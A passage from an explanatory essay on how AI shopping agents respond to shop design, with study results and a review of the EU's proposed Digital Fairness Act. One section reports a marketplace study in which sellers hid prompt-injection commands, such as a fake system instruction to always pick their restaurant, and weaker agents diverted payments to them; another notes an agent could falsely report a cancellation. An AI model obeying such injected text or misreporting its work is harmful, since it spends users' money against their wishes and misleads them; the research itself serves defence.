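*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in a more realistic web shop, with more than 80,000 trials. An agent compared two product pages and had to put the better product in its basket. The researchers varied the order and added a line of text to one page, such as one calling the product a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. Thirty people each made 50 of the same choices.

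The table shows how much a higher rating or an added line raised a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points:

| Chooser | Higher rating | Added line | Added line, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 1.4 | 9.7 |

Cherep and her co-authors overstate their case when they conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. In the ordinary trials, the added line influenced nine of the 17 models less than it influenced people. Most models responded far more to ratings than people did, but following an honest rating is not really a weakness. Still, the paper cites research showing that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality.

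The added line mattered much more when the products had the same rating and price. Agents seem to use sales talk largely to break ties, which would also explain why the grocery shop influenced them so easily. Some of the smaller models chose more crudely. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, almost always chose the product shown first.

Users can partly protect themselves by stating what they want. When the researchers told six of the models that the user didn't trust experts, the added lines lost nearly all their effect. But the models treated each stated preference as almost absolute. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, they followed the added line almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. A user who mentions a tight budget might therefore get the cheapest product even if a much better one costs slightly more.

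These models are also old, and the human comparison included only thirty participants. These participants were not buying anything for themselves, so they may have paid less attention to ratings than real customers do.

### Why long lists make agents choose worse

Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with agents for restaurants or building contractors. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, measured each customer's gain from a purchase as

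U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the items. Suppose someone wants a dish that costs $11 on average, in a restaurant with live music, so V is $22. Buying it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a gain of $12. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant without music gives a loss of $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

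In an experimental market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, welfare fell when the number of search results increased from 3 to 100. It fell by 4% when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

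The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first of three offers 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models, which chose each of three identical businesses about equally often.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list of businesses leads an AI agent to contact more unsuitable ones, whose replies fill up the text it has to work with. The first offer is then more likely to be bad, and the agent accepts it. Most explanations of human choice overload instead involve people tiring, fearing regret or putting off the decision.

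Even a slight dilution can greatly reduce the average gain. In the restaurant example, suppose all offers cost $10, the first reply comes from a random restaurant, and the agent always accepts it. If two-thirds of the restaurants it contacts are suitable, the average gain is $4.67. If only half are, it is $1. Under the search model, taking the first good offer also makes sense when waiting is a large burden, but waiting for two more replies is almost no burden for an agent.

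This weakness in agents may be much easier to fix than choice overload in people. When agents received the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. A better search tool, or a rule requiring agents to compare several offers before paying, might remove much of the problem. The experiment used models from 2025, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning.

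### Deception and obstruction aimed at agents

Sellers can also write their pages to mislead agents. Bansal and colleagues let restaurants and contractors claim false awards, invent satisfied customers or warn of food poisoning at competitors. Some used prompt injection, which hides commands to the agent in ordinary text. One description contained a fake system instruction to always choose that restaurant.

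Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, although the strongest injection had some success with Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injected commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

An agent that resists an obvious trick may still be swayed by ordinary shop design. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later version of the most resistant model, followed the satisfaction mark in the grocery shop every time. But the agents in the market test had precise requirements and knew to look for the lowest price, while those in the grocery test had little information except what the shop showed them.

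Neither shop experiment tested obstruction, since rejecting a default in the grocery shop took a single click. Extra clicks should deter an agent less than a person, but each one uses computing power, and developers may limit an agent's steps. The agents in the web shop with 17 models had to finish within ten actions. Cancelling Amazon Prime used to take six clicks even with no mistakes, so an agent limited to ten actions would have had little room for error.

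Misleading buttons are probably a bigger danger. Some Prime members pressed "End Membership" and wrongly concluded that they had cancelled. An agent could make the same mistake and tell its user that the membership was cancelled.

Agents also weaken the protection that disclosure gives. If an agent reads the note beside the train company's ticked box but doesn't mention it, the influence stays hidden from the person who pays. A design that counts as open when a person uses the site could therefore be hidden influence, in Susser and colleagues' sense, when an agent uses it.

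Halimeh and colleagues propose that websites label defaults and popularity marks in their code, so that agents can recognise and discount them. They also suggest that agents check a purchase against the user's criteria before paying. They tested neither idea. A shop that profits from its default has no reason to label it unless legally required to, but the check before payment does not need the shop's cooperation. *Don't Click That* (2026) examines another approach, training agents to resist deceptive interfaces.

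### The agent's proposal as a new default

Even a good agent's proposal acts as a new default. If the agent finds an insurance policy and asks for approval, the user can accept with one click, but checking the choice means repeating the search the agent was supposed to spare them. The proposal also looks like advice from something that knows what the user wants.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state and finds the correct price for residents, which is lower, but its proposal doesn't show that residence matters. The teacher checks the price against the website, approves it, and has to pay a surcharge on arrival.

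The researchers tested a remedy with 48 people who had some training in statistics. Participants estimated an effect, looked at an AI-generated analysis and then revised their estimate. The researchers had picked the defensible analysis with the highest or lowest result. In another task, participants saw three or nine analyses based on different assumptions.

The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the extreme result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Reliance was about 0.28 lower when people saw alternatives. Showing nine analyses helped little more than showing three, if at all. People rarely thought of alternatives by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six suggested a specific change.

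Reviewing the alternatives took more than two minutes longer, which uses up some of the time an agent saves. The task was also data analysis, so shoppers might behave differently. But if an agent showed its two or three most important assumptions, such as where the pupils live, its user would be more likely to notice a mistake.

### Whether people's choices become more alike

If many people accept the same model's suggestions, they may end up with the same things. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared people's own choices with those of a generic agent, which had no information about the person, and a personalised agent, which had a profile of them.

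In their first study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed, for 1,000 users. The researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. In the second, 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents running on GPT-5 mini chose from the same lists. The table gives the agents' difference from the human baseline as Cohen's d:

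| Measure | Generic, Facebook | Personalised, Facebook | Generic, media | Personalised, media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | no clear difference |

Generic agents pushed people towards popular choices in both studies. The effect was very large in the second, where the agent had no information about individual users and so had little basis for varying their lists. Personalised agents reduced the effect in the first study and reversed it in the second, choosing less popular items than people chose for themselves.

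The evidence that agents narrow the range of each person's choices is weaker. On a second measure of variety, based on the followers of the Facebook pages and the content of the media, personalised agents narrowed the range slightly in both studies (d = −0.09 and −0.18), but generic agents widened it. The paper's title and its warning about a flattening of human experience therefore fit generic agents better than personalised ones.

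The agent chose more popular and less varied items when it picked them one at a time instead of all together. Most personalised agents were no more likely to make unusual selections for people with unusual tastes, unless the agent had been given the user's earlier choices from the same kind of list.

### What happens when sellers change their prices

An agent that chose perfectly could still leave its user worse off if sellers responded by raising prices. The theoretical paper *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, November 2026) analyses a market with three products of different quality. A shopping platform sells two of them, and an outside shop sells the third. Without AI, shoppers compare only the platform's two products, and differences in price distract them from differences in quality. An agent considers all three and picks the best one for its user, who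 can still decline to buy it.

If prices stay the same, nobody loses by using an AI agent, because it could always choose what the person would have bought anyway. But sellers set prices knowing how customers choose, so prices may change when people use agents.

Suppose products A, B and C have qualities of 10, 9 and 5, and shoppers value each point of quality at anything from nothing to $20. Without an agent, they give quality only half its proper weight. If the platform sells A and B, the paper's formulas give these prices:

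| Product | Quality | Price without agents | Price with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $6.45 | $12.59 |
| B | 9 | $2.90 | $5.18 |
| C | 5 | shoppers don't see it | $1.44 |

Before they used agents, shoppers focused so much on price that the makers of A and B had to undercut each other. Agents weigh quality fully, so makers can charge more for a better product, and C is too poor a substitute to hold prices down. The combined revenue of A and B nearly doubles. Even though the agents never make a mistake, consumers' average gain from buying falls by about 5%.

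If the platform had sold A and C instead, agents would have had the opposite effect. Without agents, A would have had no close competitor and would have cost $28.57. Agents would have brought B into the comparison, lowering A's price to the same $12.59 and making C cheaper too. In this model, the benefit of agents depends heavily on how much competition sellers faced before.

Guo and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what its user wants and that nothing on the page can distract it. Real agents that follow satisfaction marks and accept first offers would give sellers less reason to compete on price or quality and more reason to redesign their pages. The paper notes that retailers are already changing their websites to become more visible in AI recommendations.

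## The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act and the rules it builds on

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would create legal categories for pre-ticked boxes, difficult refusals and repeated prompts. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair selling with a regulation, which applies in all 27 member states without separate national laws. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and either may change it.

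### What EU law already prohibits

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers all businesses that deal with consumers, online and offline. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, and has a general clause against conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. When authorities judge whether a practice is aggressive, they must consider any onerous or disproportionate barrier to ending a contract, so they already have a rule against friction. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about loans sold together with insurance, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

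The Consumer Rights Directive covers the train company's pre-ticked box. It requires sellers to get the buyer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the seller instead relied on a default that the buyer had to reject, the buyer can get the money back. Anyone in the EU who paid for train insurance this way is therefore entitled to a refund, but they have to know about the right and take the trouble to claim a few euros.

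Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It has two large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it doesn't cover a train company selling its own tickets. It also excludes practices covered by the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. Most familiar dark patterns are designed to get people's money or personal data, so this exclusion makes the article much less useful.

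Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

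The chatbots that promoted randomly chosen e-books would probably not meet the last condition, since picking a different $7 book does little harm. The agents that Sabour and colleagues told to recommend non-existent products come much closer to meeting it. A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm. This requirement leaves out the most common commercial case, in which a company takes a small amount from each of many people.

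Supporters of the new proposal want it to fill these gaps. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement from the European federation of consumer groups, calls the 2005 directive a safety net that needs reworking. It cites a 2022 study for the Commission that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. A figure that high could also mean that authorities haven't enforced existing rules.

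### The general ban and the blacklist

Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, the prohibition would apply to every trader with an online interface. It could cover defaults, friction, long lists or personalised presentation. Because the test is the likely effect, it could also cover a design that software produced by trial and error, even if nobody intended it to manipulate.

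Such a broad ban leaves a lot of work to regulators, who have to show what a design is likely to do. The proposal therefore adds a blacklist of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 banned practices in the whole list, ten of them dark patterns. Early commentary on the proposal describes these seven:

| Blacklisted design | What it acts on |
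|---|---|
| Extras ticked in advance | The default |
| Deliberately complicated refusal | Friction |
| Repeated prompts to reverse a decision | Friction |
| Making the highlighted option look like the only one | Beliefs about the options |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Wording |
| False claims that stock is low | Beliefs about the product |
| Fake notifications | Attention and beliefs |

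The list fits the experimental evidence fairly well. Making people take extra steps to refuse was among the most effective techniques in Luguri and Strahilevitz's tests, and some of Nouwens and colleagues' participants thought a pop-up without a "reject" button gave them no choice. The ban on pre-ticked extras would add less than it may seem to, because authorities can already penalise sellers who break the Consumer Rights Directive's rule on express consent.

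The Commission could add designs to the list through delegated acts, without a new law. EU treaties allow such acts only for non-essential parts of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether new outright bans qualify. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. They also find the word "digital" in the Act's title misleading, because the law would govern offline selling too, and they see the Act's scope and coherence as open questions.

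Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the Act's new digital rules. For example, a company required to provide an off switch could not hide it behind six menus. The Dutch court dealt with much the same problem in Meta's apps, which kept undoing users' choice of feed.

### Subscriptions and addictive features

The proposed subscription rules address both defaults and friction. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted. Sellers would also have to send reminders before renewals and let customers cancel online in a few clicks. A four-page cancellation process like Amazon's Iliad would be hard to defend under such a rule.

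Sellers might lose less from the change to free trials than they fear, because in the newspaper experiment automatic renewal deterred many readers from taking the trial. The reminders may matter more than easy cancellation because they also reach subscribers who never try to cancel. The FTC dropped a reminder requirement from its own rule.

Once a customer has accepted a paid plan, though, renewal remains the default. Companies could also leave addictive design features, which encourage excessive or compulsive use, on by default, but would have to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI.

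The Commission has chosen stricter defaults for children. The KIDS Act, which it proposed in September 2026, would ban addictive features for them. The Digital Fairness Act would keep paid virtual currencies off for minors until a parent approved, in games aimed at minors or known to attract them.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group EDRi, argues that an off switch still leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them online. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and people's experience of the services. Of the respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in, though people who answer such consultations are rarely typical users.

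The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the off switch by pointing out that many adults like these features, giving streaks for exercise and language learning as examples (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). She said the switch must be very visible. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, replied that companies should turn the features off by default.

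Virkkunen is right that one setting won't suit everyone, but that is a weak argument for leaving the features on by default. Someone who enjoys a streak in a language app would probably notice it was missing and have a good reason to turn it on, while someone who scrolls for longer than they meant to may never look for a way to turn the features off. Similarly, most people in the X experiment were using the default feed when the experiment began.

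Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens in Parliament, predicts that the off switch will become another "stupid cookie banner", making users accept or reject features whenever they open a site. But an off switch requires no banner, because a user who does nothing keeps the feature. Cookie banners spread because websites need consent to track people and keep asking for it. Turning addictive features off by default would give companies a similar reason to keep asking users to turn them on. An opt-in would therefore work much better with the blacklist's ban on repeated prompts and one setting for the whole service.

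Parliament may well demand more than an off switch, since it had already called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) notes that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

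### Profiling in advertising and prices

Articles 12 and 13 would restrict personalisation. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data, such as health or religion. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

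These thresholds are narrow. Under both articles, traders also need not collect more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but a trader that avoids finding out is harder to catch. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the option favoured in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves out this ban.

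Neither article covers personalised presentation in general. In the search model, for example, a firm gives a worse default to people who find searching a burden. The firm shows no targeted advertisements and can charge everyone the same price for the same product. The people who get the worse default are unlikely to count as vulnerable, because their only weakness is a dislike of comparing policies. An authority would have to rely on Article 10 and show that the personalised default is likely to manipulate people or distort their behaviour, even though no single customer can see that others got a better one.

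The meaning of "vulnerable" is disputed. Before the proposal, researchers whose ideas appear in the DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) wanted the law to treat exploiting "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence. They start from the view that companies' data and control of the interface can make anyone vulnerable. Article 5(3) only partly reflects this view. Besides age, disability and credulity, it lists any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can easily change how a person responds to pressure. Many such cases would probably not be grave enough to qualify under Article 5(3).

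### Choosing how much an AI agent may do

Articles 26 and 27 cover software that can make decisions with legal effect for a consumer without human intervention. Dolejš reports that the definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's, so it could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A tool would be covered even if its user approved every purchase.

Consumers would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy for the agent when they first use it: it would need their approval for every contract, only for contracts that meet criteria they set, such as those above a certain price, or for none. The trader offering the agent would have to confirm the choice in a lasting form, and consumers could change it at any time.

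This is an active choice, the design the Commission did not adopt for addictive features. It makes sense here because the level of autonomy matters a great deal and people differ in how much they trust an agent. Users would also answer only once, unlike with cookie banners. But many will have no experience of agents when they choose, and a choice screen does little for people who don't know the alternatives, as was the case with Google users who had never tried Bing.

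An agent asking for approval would have to state the price and the trader's identity, among other basic facts. That would help a user notice a high price or an unfamiliar seller. It would not have helped the teacher whose agent assumed that every pupil lived in the state, because the price was correct for residents. The proposal also does little about the agent's tendency to accept a shop's default. Article 10 protects consumers from manipulative interfaces, and courts may have to decide how it applies when only software reads the page.

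### Long lists escape the blacklist

None of the seven blacklisted designs described above concerns the number of options. Only the general ban in Article 10 could therefore stop a shop from listing thirty insurance policies to discourage comparison, unless the shop also lied about the policies or made refusal difficult.

An authority would find this hard to prove from published research, since the average effect of adding options is close to zero. The company's own test results would be much better evidence. If the company had kept the long list because more buyers stayed with its expensive default, the authority could show both the list's effect and the company's reason for using it.

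A duty to provide working filters and neutral sorting would deal with irrelevant options directly, and would also help with lists that grew long for innocent reasons. Limiting the number of options would be a poor alternative, because it would also hurt people who know what they want.

### Are repeated prompts manipulation?

The ban on repeated prompts shows how far the blacklist departs from the philosophical definitions. Suppose an app asks a user every month to share their contacts. The user doesn't want to, but has a 3% chance each time of pressing the wrong button or giving in. After two years, the chance of having agreed at least once is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Because the app stops asking only after a "yes", one lapse overrides all earlier refusals.

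These prompts are hardly manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because the user sees every prompt and can easily guess its purpose. The trickery account doesn't fit well either, since a prompt can be truthful and a user who gives in to get rid of it may have no false belief. Noggle's newer theory fits better, because someone who agrees against their better judgement has made a mistake that the app induced. The prompts also count if manipulation includes any influence that bypasses reason, to the extent that they work through tiredness or slips.

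A false claim that only five items remain is much easier to classify. It gives buyers a false belief and hides the real reason for the message, so it is manipulation under all three accounts.

Farronato and colleagues' experiment with cookie banners found no clear sign that repeated prompts wear people down. The ban on such prompts can be justified even if they aren't manipulation, because they waste people's time and reopen the choice only for people who refused.

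### Penalties and the objections from industry

The Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. For Amazon, which had sales of $638 billion in 2024, the maximum would be about $38 billion, roughly fifteen times its American settlement over Prime. In coordinated cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or €2 million if turnover is unknown. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that requires so many websites to change their designs.

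Technology companies object that the EU should enforce its existing laws before adding new ones. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, sets out the position of the trade association CCIA Europe, which argues that the Digital Services Act, the GDPR and the Consumer Rights Directive already regulate many of the same practices, and that several authorities would supervise similar practices under different laws. The association also warns that companies may have to monitor customers and process sensitive data to predict which of them are vulnerable.

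Supporters respond well to the demand for enforcement by pointing out that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, so it needs a regulation before it can act against companies itself. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already, but proving unfairness case by case hasn't stopped it. A blacklist of banned practices makes those cases much simpler.

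The complaint about overlap is stronger, and Domínguez de Olazábal partly shares it. She wants the text to clarify whether a feature can break the general ban even if users can switch it off, because companies might otherwise use the switch as a defence. On vulnerability, the proposal's assurance that traders need not collect more data appears in the articles on advertising and prices, so it doesn't fully answer the worry about Article 5(3), which applies more widely.

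The two sides also measure the benefits differently. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) estimates that unfair digital practices cause at least €7.9 billion of financial harm a year. The Commission's impact assessment, which Domínguez de Olazábal cites, estimates that the Act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, but that figure includes the value of lost time. As with cookie banners, much of the total may depend on the value assigned to a few seconds of a person's time.

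CCIA Europe's most specific objection is that the ban on repeated prompts could also block reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. Such reminders can prevent serious losses, so the final text should probably allow them. But companies could easily abuse an exception that covered anything they call a security message.

### South Korea and California

South Korea already regulates repeated prompts more narrowly. Amendments to its e-commerce law, in force since February 2025, prohibit six kinds of dark pattern, including repeatedly asking consumers to change a decision. But a company may ask again if it lets consumers turn off such requests for at least seven days. This would allow most security reminders, though an app could still ask every week.

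The Korean law also prohibits offering a product with the purchase already selected, which directly covers the train company's box. It bans obstacles to cancellation, as well as designs that make one option look more important than another or appear to be the only one. Its six categories don't include long lists of options, and neither does the EU's blacklist as commentators describe it.

California's privacy regulations require symmetrical choices, meaning that refusing to share data can't take longer or be harder than agreeing to share it. A banner that offers "Accept All" beside "More Information" breaks this rule. Consent that a company obtains through a dark pattern is invalid, so the company loses the benefit of the design and can also be fined.

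The Californian rules also address intent more explicitly than most definitions of manipulation. A company's intent is relevant but not decisive, and an interface may count as a dark pattern if the company knows about its effect and doesn't fix it. If software learned by trial and error to hide the refusal button, the company could not excuse itself by showing that nobody designed the page that way.
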